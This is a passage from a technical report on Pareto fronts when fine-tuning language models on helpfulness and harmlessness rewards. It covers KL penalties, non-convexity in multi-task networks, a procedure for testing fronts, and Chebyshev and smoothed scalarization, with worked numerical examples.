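The dip appears because the middle policy has moved much less from the reference. At w = 1, A beats B by six points and C by ten, so producing A nearly every time is worth a large penalty. At w = 0.5, A and C each beat B by just one point, so the best policy stays close to uniform and still returns B 23% of the time. Switching to the coin's distribution would add 0.19 to each reward but increase the penalty by 0.45.

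One way to check for this is to plot the rewards net of the penalty, which puts the midpoint of the specialists at (3.21, 3.21) and the middle policy well above it at (4.72, 4.72). Another is to repeat the middle run with a smaller β. In the example, β ≈ 0.43 produces exactly the coin's distribution and removes the dip, with a divergence of 0.25, still well below the specialists' 0.87. More generally, if the developer caps the divergence at the same value for every run instead of fixing β, the front of rewards alone is also convex, because the policies under the cap form a convex set and expected rewards are linear on it.

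It is unclear how often this effect matters in practice. Jiang and colleagues scored their Reddit summarisation models with and without the penalty, with β = 0.05. Leaving out the penalty raised the evenly weighted models' hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.00 and their gap ratio from 5.89 to 6.01. The choice of axes made little difference there, but it could matter more with a stronger penalty.

### What a trained network can represent

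The convexity argument assumes that the model can produce every mixture. Theorem 4.1 in *Panacea* makes this explicit. It states that training on randomly drawn weights recovers the entire Pareto front, for weighted sums and for Chebyshev scalarization, under two assumptions:

- for every choice of weights, the trained model reaches the maximum of the combined objective
- at any fixed weights, the model could represent every possible probability distribution over responses

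The proof for weighted sums, as above, uses a coin flip to choose between two policies. Zhong and colleagues claim that the mixture's objectives equal the average of the two policies' objectives. With a KL penalty, this is true only if one computes the penalty separately for the policy the coin selects. The divergence of the mixture's actual output distribution is usually smaller than the average of the two policies' divergences, as in the example where the penalty fell from 2.20 to 0.81. This correction works in the theorem's favour, because a smaller penalty gives the mixture a higher score than the proof needs.

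The theorem is also stated only for "almost every preference", so it may fail for a set of weights that random sampling has zero chance of drawing. Without a penalty this would be a serious gap, since a whole straight piece of the front can depend on one such weight. With the KL penalty, the optimum is unique and changes continuously with w, so the optima at nearby weights closely approximate those at the exceptions.

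Zhong and colleagues describe both assumptions as easy to satisfy, which seems too generous. They fine-tune a small set of added parameters, which they say typically number nearly 20 million for a 7-billion-parameter model. That is far too few to set the probability of every possible response to every prompt independently. However, the convexity argument requires only that the network can match or beat each mixture of two policies it can already represent, which is a weaker condition.

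Some networks can't randomise between behaviours. For example, a network might have a single adjustable parameter that moves its behaviour from always C, through always B, to always A. It can't toss a coin between A and C, so its front is non-convex around B. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, found that weighted sums can miss part of the front when several tasks share a small network. They also show that choosing at random between two networks solves the problem. The expected loss is then the weighted average of the two networks' losses, so the attainable region becomes convex. Hu and colleagues point out that this works because the pair can represent more than either network alone.

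For a developer with two specialist models, tossing a weighted coin to choose which one answers each request is a useful baseline. It can reach every average on the line between them without further training, although both models have to be available. If another method produces a model below that line, the developer could get better averages on both rewards with the coin.

A system that always returns the most probable response is deterministic, even if the trained policy is randomised. With the uniform reference in the example, it would return A for every w above 0.5 and C for every w below 0.5, whatever the value of β. Its front on this prompt contains only A and C, even though training found the right distribution each time.

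### Average scores and single responses

Flipping a coin between A and C gives better average scores than B, but half of the users get everything they asked for, however harmful, and the other half get a flat refusal. In a product that needs at least 3 on both scores, B passes but A and C both fail.

For this reason, researchers in multi-objective reinforcement learning distinguish two criteria. Let u be a utility function that turns a pair of scores into one number.

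- Scalarised expected return (SER) averages the scores first and then applies the utility: u(E[r]).
- Expected scalarised return (ESR) applies the utility to each outcome and then averages: E[u(r)].

If u is a weighted sum, the two are equal, because the order of averaging and weighting makes no difference. If u is the lower of the two scores, they rank the policies in opposite ways:

| Policy | SER | ESR |
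|---|---|---|
| Always B | 4 | 4 |
| Fair coin between A and C | 5 | 0 |

*A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) has a similar example, where one policy averages 1.5 times as much as another on both objectives but has zero utility in every run. The survey mentions medical treatment as a case for ESR. Each patient goes through the treatment once, so a good average over other patients does not help a patient who had a bad outcome.

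According to the survey, as quoted in *Scalarisation-based risk concepts for robust multi-objective optimisation* (2024), SER suits cases where "the policy will be used many times and return accumulates across episodes". A deployed language model is used many times, but whether its return accumulates depends on the objective. Computing costs add up across requests, so an average is a sensible measure of them. A dangerous answer to one person and a needless refusal to another don't cancel out, so an average can hide failures that the developer needs to know about.

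The same problem arises in the four-treasure version of Deep Sea Treasure if the number of steps has a hard limit. Going to the nearest treasure 30% of the time and the farthest 70% of the time takes eight steps and earns 73 on average, compared with 40 for the direct eight-step route. But if the submarine only has air for eight steps, every trip to the farthest treasure fails, which is 70% of trips.

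Unsupported points therefore matter again when each response has to be acceptable on its own. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) similarly concludes that policies in the non-convex parts of a front are valuable to a user who has a non-linear utility, wants a deterministic policy and judges each run separately.

Training for ESR can be harder. Many reinforcement-learning methods estimate an action's value by adding its immediate reward to the estimated value of what follows. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* explains that a non-linear utility of the total can't be split up this way, which rules out many standard methods. If the reward models score each response only once, at the end, the developer can avoid this problem by applying the utility to the two scores before training. The problem remains when the utility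 depends on the total over a long conversation with a score for every turn.

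## Testing whether a trained model's front is non-convex

A network of limited size may be unable to reproduce the behavior of choosing between two models at random, so its front can have a non-convex region even though the set of all policies is convex. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice, so a developer has to test for non-convexity.

Most of the evidence comes from multi-task learning, where one network learns several prediction tasks at once. The tasks share most of the network, and each has its own output layer, called a head. Training minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses. This report treats objectives as quantities to maximise, so the scores below rise as the losses fall.

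### A network with too few hidden units

Hu and colleagues studied a two-layer linear network trained on k tasks with the same inputs. The first layer turns each input into q numbers, the hidden units. The second layer has one head per task, which predicts that task's target from a weighted combination of the hidden units. When q is smaller than k, the tasks compete for hidden units.

The case of one hidden unit is the easiest to picture. Let ŷᵢ be the vector of the best linear predictions for task i, with one entry per training example. The hidden unit also outputs one number per example, which gives another vector. Only its direction matters, because each head can rescale it. If s is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the score for task i is

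rᵢ = (ŷᵢ · s)²

and the loss is a constant minus this score. Before squaring, the k numbers ŷᵢ · s trace out the surface of an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, as s turns. Squaring removes their signs, which folds the ellipsoid's 2ᵏ combinations of signs into the region where no score is negative. Since s and −s give the same scores, the attainable set consists of 2^(k−1) surfaces. Three tasks give four surfaces.

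The front can have valleys where these surfaces meet. A weighted sum selects a point only if the sliding plane can touch the front there without cutting through it. At the bottom of a valley, the plane would have to match the slopes of both surfaces, which is impossible if the slopes differ. Hu and colleagues call this gradient disagreement.

Take three tasks with these best predictions:

- ŷ₁ = (0.894, 0, 0.447)
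- ŷ₂ = (−0.447, 0.775, 0.447)
- ŷ₃ = (−0.447, −0.775, 0.447)

Each vector has length 1, so the highest possible score is 1. The direction s = (1, 0, 0) scores (0.8, 0.2, 0.2), and by symmetry two other directions score (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.2, 0.8). The balanced network, with s = (−0.894, 0, 0.447), scores (0.36, 0.36, 0.36), at a point where three surfaces meet. This point is Pareto optimal because no direction scores at least 0.36 on every task and more on one. But as with response B, no weighted sum selects it. The other three points average (0.4, 0.4, 0.4), so at least one of them has a higher weighted total for any choice of weights.

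(Hu and colleagues draw a similar example, but the vectors they print for it don't quite work. The point where three surfaces meet scores about 0.22 on every task, while s = (1, 0, 0) scores 0.96, 0.24 and 0.24, so the balanced point is dominated. Their theorem does not depend on this example.)

### When weighted sums reach the whole front

With one hidden unit, weighted sums reach the whole front if we can flip the signs of some of the vectors ŷᵢ so that no two have a negative inner product. Flipping a sign doesn't change the front, because a head can reverse it. In the example, every pair has an inner product of −0.2. Flipping ŷ₁ makes two of the inner products positive, but the one between ŷ₂ and ŷ₃ stays negative, and every other choice of flips also leaves at least one negative.

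Hu and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient, and that it is also necessary if the front is connected and the relevant meeting point is not on the front's edge. For three tasks, they need neither assumption. With k − 1 hidden units, the attainable set again has 2^(k−1) surfaces, and the same condition applies to the inverse of the matrix of inner products rather than to the matrix itself. They do not analyse the cases in between.

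The one-unit condition becomes much harder to satisfy as tasks are added. If the vectors are independent draws from a distribution symmetric around zero, the probability that it holds is 2^(−O(k²)), which shrinks faster than exponentially in the number of tasks, k. With two tasks, however, the condition always holds, because flipping one vector is enough to satisfy it. The theorem therefore gives no example of a weighted sum failing on two objectives, which is the case most developers of helpful and harmless models face. It also doesn't show that weighted sums work for those models, since language models are not linear.

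### The robot-arm experiment

Hu and colleagues also tested the theory on SARCOS, a dataset for predicting the torques of a robot arm from its positions, velocities and accelerations. They used a network with one hidden unit and 40,000 training examples to predict three of the seven torques, a set for which the condition fails. For each of 100,000 random weightings of the three losses, they computed the best network exactly, so poor training could not explain gaps in the front. The solutions were concentrated near the corners of the front and along parts of its edges, leaving much of the centre empty.

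They then ran two versions of the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), which searches at each step for a change that improves every task. Both found balanced solutions in the centre. Hu and colleagues confirmed that choosing between weighted-sum networks by coin toss would still have beaten those solutions on average.

MGDA was less reliable than the plotted results may suggest. Hu and colleagues ran each version 300 times with different random seeds, but plotted only 198 runs for the standard version and 240 for the faster one. They left out runs with a squared error above 1 on any task. Because they had scaled the data to have variance 1, each omitted run did worse on some task than always predicting the average. Setting that task's head to zero would have reduced its error without affecting the other tasks, so the omitted solutions were dominated.

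### What more capacity changes

If a linear network has at least as many hidden units as tasks, every task can reach its best score at once. The front on the training data is then a single point, and any positive weights will reach it. Hu and colleagues show a similar result for non-linear networks, where a two-layer network with n × k hidden units can perfectly fit n training examples of each of k tasks. For the robot-arm data that would be 120,000 hidden units, although a smaller network might be enough.

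This does not carry over to a language model with two rewards. In multi-task learning, each task has its own output, so a large enough network can get all of them right. Helpfulness and harmlessness are two scores for the same response, and adding capacity does not make response A harmless. Extra capacity can fill in a non-convex region of the front by letting the network imitate more mixtures, but the trade-off between A and C remains.

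### Benchmarks where the weighted sum did as well

The theorem appeared during a debate about specialised multi-task optimisers, algorithms such as MGDA that use each task's gradient separately to compute an update. Their inventors usually claimed that these optimisers outperformed a weighted sum.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared several specialised optimisers with the plain sum of the losses. The tests covered image classification with 2 and 40 tasks, street scenes, and simulated robots learning 10 and 50 tasks. No specialised optimiser consistently beat the plain sum when the plain sum was used with standard regularisation, which reduces overfitting. On the 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with three of the specialised optimisers.

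*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) similarly found, in large experiments on language and vision tasks, that specialised multi-task methods brought no improvement beyond what traditional optimisation could achieve. Kurin and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that tuning the weights of the sum is enough to match the specialised methods.

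In *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (December 2025), Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis compare fronts directly. They trained one network to edit the parameters of others that classified people in Adult, a census dataset often used to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000. One objective was to keep each network's outputs close to the original ones, and the other was fairness, measured by the largest gap between genders in true-positive or false-positive rates. They trained the editor with a weighted sum and with Exact Pareto Optimal search, which does not need a convex front, and describe the two fronts as "qualitatively similar". But the search covered a large part of the front with fewer settings.

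This is evidence against a large dent in that problem, because if there were one, the search should have found models where the weighted sum found none. It is weaker evidence against small dents, since Kalogeropoulos and colleagues give no numerical measure of the difference. Each point is also an average over many edited networks. An editor that changes some networks heavily and others lightly can approximate a mixture of two policies, much as a language model can by treating different prompts differently. The front of averages may therefore be smoother than the front for any single network.

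### How both results can be true

A weighted sum can get the best score on a benchmark and still miss part of the front. The theorem is about whether some weights select a given point, but most of the benchmarks of 2022 ranked methods by score, often an average over tasks. In the three-task example, the balanced network averages 0.36 and the three lopsided ones each average 0.40. Ranking by average would put the balanced network last, even though it is the only one with at least 0.3 on every task.

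The model's capacity also matters. On the 40-task dataset, Kurin and colleagues found that without regularisation, the plain sum and most of the specialised optimisers quickly reduced each task's training loss towards its lowest possible value. The training front must have been close to a single point, with almost no non-convex region for a weighted sum to miss. The remaining differences between methods were mostly in how much they overfitted.

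Hu and colleagues object to the theory that Xin and colleagues offer, because it assumes convexity and so cannot explain results from neural networks, but they do not dispute the empirical findings. They prove that some points cannot be reached, but they do not estimate how deep the non-convex regions are in a large network. None of this work establishes whether a particular pair of rewards and a particular language model will produce a non-convex region deep enough to matter.

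### A test procedure

A developer can look for a non-convex region in five steps. The test is unnecessary if a randomised mixture of models is acceptable.

1. **Sweep the weights with several seeds.** Keep the starting model, β, the training data and the number of steps the same, and score every model on the same held-out prompts. At the 9.3 hours per run that Lee and colleagues reported, eleven weights with three seeds each would take about 300 hours on an A100. It is cheaper to start with one seed and add more at the ends of any gap.
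2. **Draw the convex hull of the scores.** Only its upper-right edge matters. Look at individual runs before averaging over seeds. If some seeds at w = 0.5 end at A and others at C, their average is near (5, 5), where there is no model.
3. **Look for jumps.** Add weights between the two models on either side of a gap. The gap is suspicious if it does not shrink, or if seeds at one weight split between its two ends.
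4. **Search the gap with a method that can reach unsupported points.** Chebyshev scalarization and constraints on one of the rewards are two options. Use several seeds and at least as much training as in the sweep.
5. **Check any model found there.** No model from the sweep should dominate it, and it should lie below the hull by more than the noise.

For the last step, call the models on either side of the gap P and Q and the new model X. Choose the weights at which P and Q have equal totals:

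w₁ = (Q₂ − P₂) / ( (Q₂ − P₂) + (P₁ − Q₁) )

with w₂ = 1 − w₁. The depth of X below the hull is P's weighted total minus X's. Suppose P averages (8, 2), Q averages (2, 8) and X averages (4.4, 4.4). Then w₁ = 0.5, the totals are 5 and 4.4, and the depth is 0.6.

Whether 0.6 is a lot depends on how much the runs vary. X is opposite the midpoint of P and Q, so the standard error of the depth is

√( se(X)² + ¼ se(P)² + ¼ se(Q)² )

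where se is the standard error of each model's weighted total. If these totals have a standard deviation of 0.3 across five seeds, each se is 0.13 and the depth has a standard error of 0.16. The dent is then 3.7 standard errors deep. With a standard deviation of 1 it would be only 1.1 standard errors deep, which could easily be chance. The choice of prompts adds further noise, which the developer can estimate by repeating the calculation on random resamples of them.

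A model on or above the line shows that the sweep missed a supported trade-off there. A model below the line is less conclusive, because the search might have missed a better one. Training X further on the weighted sum, with the weights above, provides another check. If X's total rises above that of P and Q, the front has no non-convex region there. If X moves to P or Q instead, a non-convex region is the more likely explanation, though training could also have failed to find a better model.

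### False alarms

A model that has not finished training lies below the hull, as does a model in a non-convex region of the front. The risk of confusing the two is greater with MGDA because it can stop wherever no small change improves every task, even if a better network exists. Kurin and colleagues found that MGDA and another optimiser, IMTL, ended with higher training losses than training on the plain sum of the losses. A balanced model from such a method is therefore weak evidence of a non-convex region until further training has failed to improve it.

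Methods that can reach unsupported points also leave gaps and dominated models. Wei and Niethammer (2021), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Pareto Front*, used Chebyshev scalarization to trade accuracy against fairness on Adult. They trained 1,500 networks, one for each of 15 weights on each of 100 random train-test splits. With gender as the sensitive attribute, only 44 were undominated, which they attribute mainly to imperfect optimisation. Many different weights gave nearly identical networks. They did not run a weighted sum on the same objectives, so their results can't show whether the front was non-convex.

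Models trained with the same β can end up at different KL divergences from the reference model, which can make the rewards dip in the middle even when the front is convex. Conversely, if the search in step 4 lets X move further from the reference than P and Q did, X may rise above the line and hide a real non-convex region. The developer should therefore compare models at similar divergences.

Models that are Pareto-optimal on the training data may be dominated on new data. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues make this point about Exact Pareto Optimal search, whose guarantee covers only the training data. They chose their models on validation data and plotted them on separate test data, which avoids selecting models that did well on the test data by chance.

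All the models also need to be evaluated on the same test set. Wei and Niethammer pooled networks from 100 splits, each with its own test set, and kept the undominated ones. That selection favours networks whose test set happened to be easy. One luckily high score can push the convex hull outwards and make ordinary models nearby appear to lie in a non-convex region.

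## Chebyshev scalarization

To search a suspected dent in a front, a developer needs a training objective that can prefer a point below the hull. The standard choice is Chebyshev scalarization, also spelled Tchebycheff. It starts from an ideal point u, made of the best attainable score on each objective taken alone, and minimises the largest weighted shortfall from it:

maxᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ − rᵢ)

In the running example, u = (10, 10). If both weights are 1, A's shortfalls are 0 and 10, C's are 10 and 0, and B's are 6 and 6. The largest shortfall is 10 for A and C but only 6 for B, so B wins. The weights don't have to add up to 1, because multiplying both by the same positive number leaves the ranking unchanged. If they do add up to 1, B wins whenever the weight on helpfulness is between 0.375 and 0.625.

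If the developer applies the Chebyshev formula to average scores, choosing between A and C with a fair coin still beats B, because the average scores are only 5 short on each objective.

The points whose largest weighted shortfall from u is at most c fill a quadrant whose corner lies c/w₁ to the left of u and c/w₂ below it. As c grows, the corner moves away from u in a straight line until the quadrant touches an attainable point. The corner can reach into a dent in the front, but a straight line approaching from the same side would first hit the points on either side of the dent.

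### Reaching every Pareto-optimal point

Let z be any Pareto-optimal point, and let u be strictly better than z on every objective. The right weights are

wᵢ = 1 / (uᵢ − zᵢ)

1. With these weights, every weighted shortfall of z is exactly 1.
2. Suppose another attainable point r had a largest weighted shortfall below 1. Then uᵢ − rᵢ would be smaller than uᵢ − zᵢ for every i.
3. So r would beat z on every objective, which is impossible because z is Pareto optimal.

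Another point r can tie with z at these weights only if its scores are identical, because a largest shortfall of exactly 1 would make r at least as good as z on every objective, and therefore equal to it. The proof does not depend on the shape of the front. In *Smooth Tchebycheff Scalarization for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attribute the result that this method can find every Pareto-optimal point to Bowman (1976) and to Steuer and Choo's *An interactive weighted Tchebycheff procedure for multiple objective programming* (1983).

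For B, the formula gives two weights of 1/6. For A, it fails if u = (10, 10), because A has no shortfall in helpfulness, so calculating the first weight would require dividing by zero. *A New Scalarization and Numerical Method for Constructing Weak Pareto Front* (Dutta and Kaya, 2011) avoids this by moving u slightly beyond the best attainable scores. With u = (10.1, 10.1), weights of 10 and about 0.1 select A.

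A developer searching for z can't use the formula, because it requires knowing z. As Yao, Zhao and Zhang note in *In-Context Preference-Conditioned Pareto Set Learning from Limited Offline Data* (2026), each Pareto-optimal solution has weights that select it, but nobody knows them beforehand. The developer therefore still has to sweep over the weights. Yao and colleagues also allow for the possibility that the best solution changes abruptly as the weights change, which would make it harder to train one network that takes the weights as an input.

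### Ties and the augmented version

Suppose a response at (4, 5) is also available. It dominates B, but its shortfalls are 6 and 5, so the two responses tie when both weights are 1. Even a response at (4, 9) would only tie with B. The method can therefore return a point that is only weakly Pareto optimal. If just one option has the smallest value, it must be Pareto optimal, because any option that dominated it would have a value at least as small.

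Ties also cause a practical problem in training. When helpfulness has the larger weighted shortfall, improving harmlessness doesn't change the objective, even if the improvement wouldn't reduce helpfulness.

Steuer and Choo proposed a remedy, the augmented version, which Bauß and Stiglmayr (2023) describe in *Augmenting Bi-objective Branch and Bound by Scalarization-Based Information*. It adds a small multiple ρ of the summed shortfalls:

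maxᵢ wᵢ(uᵢ − rᵢ) + ρ Σᵢ (uᵢ − rᵢ)

With weights of 1, B now totals 6 + 12ρ and the response at (4, 5) totals 6 + 11ρ, so the better response wins for any positive ρ. (Some papers turn the signs round. *ParetoChat*, for example, maximises the smallest weighted surplus over a reference point.)

If ρ is too large, the scalarization again misses unsupported points. If only A, B and C are available, A's total is 10 + 10ρ, so B is no longer optimal once ρ exceeds 2. As ρ grows, the ranking depends increasingly on the sum of the shortfalls, and minimising that sum is the same as maximising the sum of the rewards with equal weights.

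The limit on ρ can be much lower than 2. Suppose there is another response at (3.9, 6), which is 0.1 points less helpful than B and 2 points more harmless. With weights of 1, its scalarized value is 6.1 + 10.1ρ, and it beats B once ρ exceeds about 0.053. *Approximate solutions to the multiple-choice knapsack problem by multiobjectivization and Chebyshev scalarization* (2023) gives a general bound for a finite list of options. With two objectives, if two Pareto-optimal options have different totals, the one with the lower total is still better on one objective. Its lead on that objective, divided by the difference between the totals, gives a ratio for the pair. Every Pareto-optimal option stays reachable if ρ is below the smallest of these ratios. The paper places the weights slightly differently, but its rule gives the same limits for B, 4/2 = 2 against A and 0.1/1.9 ≈ 0.053 against the new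 response.

Many developers would be glad to lose B in the second case, since giving up 0.1 points of helpfulness to gain 2 points of harmlessness is a good trade. A moderate ρ discards the points that are hardest to justify, and ρ becomes a problem only when it is large enough to discard reasonable compromises.

Bauß and Stiglmayr warn that a very small ρ can cause numerical difficulties. For two objectives, they use a rule by Dächert and colleagues that adapts ρ to the region they are searching. *Efficient anytime algorithms to solve the bi-objective Next Release Problem* (2024) uses the same method and gives ρ the largest value allowed in each region. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) sets ρ to 0.001, with every criterion scaled from 0 to 1, and does not test other values. A term that small can break exact ties in a precise calculation,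 but it may be too weak to have much effect when reward estimates are noisy.

### Choosing the ideal point and the scales

The specialist models provide a first estimate of u. The helpfulness specialist's average helpfulness gives u₁, and the harmlessness specialist's average harmlessness gives u₂. Both estimates include a small margin in case neither run found the best attainable score.

Setting u too low makes the ends of the front unreachable. With u = (8, 8), a response at (8, 1) has shortfalls of 0 and 7, while A has −2 and 8. The response at (8, 1) then beats A for every pair of positive weights, although A is Pareto optimal. Setting u too high leaves every point reachable but confines the weights that select points between the ends to a narrow range. With u = (100, 100), B is selected only when the weight on helpfulness is between 0.490 and 0.510.

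Dutta and Kaya nevertheless recommend moving u well away from the front, because the resulting points are more evenly spaced. They avoid the squeeze by finding the directions from u to the two ends of the front and spacing their weights only between those directions.

A developer can search one gap by deliberately using a lower u. Bauß and Stiglmayr first find supported points with weighted sums, then take two neighbours and build a local ideal point from the better score on each objective. For models P = (8, 2) and Q = (2, 8), this gives u = (8, 8). A model at (4.4, 4.4) is 3.6 short of u on both objectives, while P and Q are each 6 short on one, so training can prefer the model in the gap.

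The rewards also need a common scale. In the senator example, the gap in harmlessness is about 4.5 times the gap in helpfulness. If other responses existed all along the straight line between the refusal and the response with the address, the method with equal weights and raw scores would pick the one 82% of the way to the refusal, where both shortfalls are about 8.3 points. Dividing each shortfall by the range of its reward would move the choice to the halfway point.

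*Divide and Conquer* (2024) scales each objective by the distance between its ideal value and its nadir, the worst value among the Pareto-optimal points. *A study of column generation embedded in scalarization methods* (2026) does the same for two objectives, using the scores at the two ends of the front. Wei and Niethammer took the lowest and highest values of each measure over all mini-batches of a training run that optimized only that measure. This is convenient, but one unusual batch can determine the scale.

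### What the weights mean

In a weighted sum, w = (0.8, 0.2) makes one point of helpfulness worth four points of harmlessness. In Chebyshev scalarization, the same weights set a direction from the ideal point. The method aims for the point where the weighted shortfalls are equal, which means the shortfall in harmlessness is four times the shortfall in helpfulness.

The table compares the two readings on the curves from earlier, with u = (10, 10).

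| Front | Weights | Weighted sum selects | Chebyshev selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter circle | (0.5, 0.5) | (7.1, 7.1) | (7.1, 7.1) |
| Quarter circle | (0.8, 0.2) | (9.7, 2.4) | (8.7, 4.9) |
| Inward-bending curve | (0.5, 0.5) | A or C | (2.5, 2.5) |
| Inward-bending curve | (0.8, 0.2) | A | (7.5, 0.2) |

A developer who switches methods should therefore not expect the same weights to give the same trade-offs, even on a convex front. Some papers also state their weights as the direction from u, which is proportional to (1/w₁, 1/w₂). *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* warns against confusing the two conventions, because a larger inverse weight means less emphasis on the objective.

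Equal shortfalls are possible only if the front has a point in the chosen direction. Among A, B and C, weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give a direction slightly away from B but still select it. Dutta and Kaya propose a variant that forces the solution to lie exactly in the chosen direction, which spaces solutions better where the front has weakly optimal stretches. But if the front has a break in that direction, the variant can return a dominated point, so they remove dominated points at the end.

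Evenly spaced weights can bunch the models together here too, so Wei and Niethammer spaced theirs roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale.

### Training on a maximum

On the inward-bending curve, minimizing the largest shortfall moves training towards the middle, whereas a weighted sum pushed it towards one of the ends. With weights of 1, the largest shortfall is 10(1 − t²) when t is below 0.5 and 10(2t − t²) when t is above 0.5. The first expression falls as t rises and the second falls as t drops, so a run that starts anywhere between the ends moves towards t = 0.5, the point (2.5, 2.5).

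Gradient descent doesn't settle at t = 0.5, because the slope there jumps from −10 to +10 instead of shrinking to zero. With updates of 0.01 times the slope, a run at t = 0.55 moves to 0.46 and then back to 0.552. It keeps crossing t = 0.5 and stays within 0.1 of it. Updates a tenth as large eventually keep the run within 0.01, but it needs about ten times as many to get that close.

The solution usually lies at the kink, where the weighted shortfalls are equal. Lin and colleagues report that, for convex problems, simple gradient methods can need on the order of 1/ε² updates to get within ε of the best value when the objective has kinks, compared with 1/ε when it is smooth. Ten times the accuracy then takes a hundred times as many updates instead of ten times as many. Wei and Niethammer describe the Chebyshev scheme as no more computationally burdensome than a weighted sum, which is true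 of a single update but not necessarily of a whole run.

Dutta and Kaya describe one way to remove the kink, which is to introduce an extra variable γ and minimise it subject to wᵢ(uᵢ − rᵢ) ≤ γ for every objective. The new problem has the same solutions and is smooth if the rewards are, but the training algorithm has to handle one constraint per objective.

### Smoothing the maximum

Lin and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth approximation:

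τ · log Σᵢ exp( wᵢ(uᵢ − rᵢ) / τ )

The parameter τ (μ in Lin and colleagues' notation) sets the amount of smoothing. For m objectives, the smoothed value is never below the largest weighted shortfall and exceeds it by at most τ log m, which is about 0.69τ for two objectives.

Each update now blends the updates for the separate objectives, with more weight on whichever is further behind. With weights of 1 and τ = 1, an objective 2 points further behind than the other gets about 88% of the weight in the blend. At τ = 10 it gets 55%. On the inward-bending curve, smoothing with τ = 1 stops the bouncing. With the same step size as before, the run moves from t = 0.55 to 0.514 after one update and 0.503 after two. If τ is above 5, the run moves away from the midpoint, as it did under the weighted sum.

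The running example has a similar limit. The table gives the smoothed values with weights of 1, where lower is better.

| τ | A or C | B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | 6.7 | B |
| 10 | 13.1 | 12.9 | B |
| 20 | 19.5 | 19.9 | A and C |

The change happens at τ ≈ 12.2. With very heavy smoothing, the formula is nearly a constant plus the average weighted shortfall, so it ranks options as a weighted sum would. This threshold depends on the scale of the weights and rewards. Halving both weights to 0.5 halves it to about 6.1, so a value of τ copied from another project is of little use unless the scales match.

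Smoothing also breaks ties, because every shortfall with a positive weight affects the objective, so (4, 5) beats (4, 4) at any τ. Lin and colleagues prove that if all the weights are positive, any minimiser of the smoothed objective is Pareto optimal. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) extends this advantage to reinforcement learning.

The guarantee of completeness for the smoothed objective has more conditions. Each problem has a threshold τ*, and for every smoothing parameter τ below it, each Pareto-optimal solution minimises the smoothed objective for some weights. On a convex front, any τ works. For other fronts, the proof assumes a smooth surface with bounded curvature and no points that are merely weakly optimal. Curvature matters because smoothing rounds off the corner of the quadrant, and a point in a dent is reachable only if the rounded corner bends more sharply than the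 front does. The theorem doesn't give the value of τ*, which depends on the unknown front.

The fronts of Hu and colleagues' linear networks have valleys where surfaces meet, which violate the smoothness assumption. A smooth contour has only one slope at each point, so it can't touch the bottom of a valley without crossing one of those surfaces. The smoothed method therefore can't reach that point, however small τ is.

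The smoothed objective can still get close to a target point z. With weights wᵢ = 1/(uᵢ − zᵢ), all of z's weighted shortfalls are 1, so its smoothed value is 1 + τ log m. The minimiser's smoothed value is no higher than this, and none of its weighted shortfalls can exceed its smoothed value. The minimiser's shortfall on each objective is therefore at most a fraction τ log m larger than z's, whatever the shape of the front. With two objectives and τ = 0.1, that fraction is 7%, so a developer aiming at B would get at least 3.58 on both scores.

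### How the smoothed version performed

Lin and colleagues tested single balanced networks on NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes with three prediction tasks. They measured the average change in performance relative to training a separate network for each task. The plain maximum scored −5.67%, an equally weighted sum of the losses +0.88%, and the smoothed maximum +8.54%. The order was the same on an image-classification dataset and a molecular one, although on the images the gap between the plain maximum and the equal weights was well within the noise. So a method that can theoretically reach every trade-off can still train worse than a weighted sum. These results don't measure coverage of the front, since each method produced only one trade-off.

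A second experiment did. Lin and colleagues trained networks that take the weights as input and output a solution, on six synthetic problems and five engineering designs. They measured how much hypervolume the learned front lacked compared with the true one, so lower is better. Three of the designs show the range of results:

| Design problem | Weighted sum | Chebyshev | Smoothed Chebyshev |
|---|---|---|---|
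| Rocket injector | 0.142 | 0.0273 | 0.0108 |
| Disc brake | 0.0405 | 0.0378 | 0.0279 |
| Hatch cover | 0.00789 | 0.0101 | 0.00797 |

The smoothed version did best on ten of the eleven problems and slightly worse than the weighted sum on the hatch cover problem. On the rocket injector problem, its missing hypervolume was 92% smaller than the weighted sum's.

The best amount of smoothing varied by problem. In a separate test on the rocket injector, the missing hypervolume rose from 0.0195 at τ = 0.01 to 0.0324 at τ = 1, which is worse than the plain maximum. None of the four settings in that test reproduces the 0.0108 in the main comparison, so the size of the advantage on this problem is uncertain. Lin and colleagues also tried reducing τ gradually during training but saw no clear improvement, and used a fixed value throughout.

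### Local optima

All of these guarantees assume that training finds the global optimum of the scalarised problem, which gradient training on a large network does not ensure. Lin and colleagues prove that if the gradient of the smoothed objective is zero, the model is Pareto stationary, which means roughly that no small change improves every objective at once. As with MGDA, such a model can still be far from the front.

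For example, suppose a run starts at the helpfulness specialist, A, and every small change to its parameters makes harmlessness worse. With equal weights, the run stays at A, where the largest shortfall is 10, even if there is a model elsewhere like B, which scores better on the scalarised objective because its largest shortfall is 6.

Lin and colleagues argue that a local optimum is usually good enough in deep learning. That may be true for a developer who needs one good model, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants to know whether a front is complete. An empty region after a Chebyshev sweep could mean either that no model exists there or that training failed to find it. Starting runs from several different models, including averages of the specialists, makes it easier to distinguish the two cases.

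## Constraints and other methods that reach non-convex regions

Chebyshev scalarization needs weights, and a developer can't tell in advance which trade-off a given set of weights will produce. It is often easier to say how harmless a model has to be. The ε-constraint method uses that number directly, maximising one reward subject to a floor ε on the other:

maximise r₁ subject to r₂ ≥ ε

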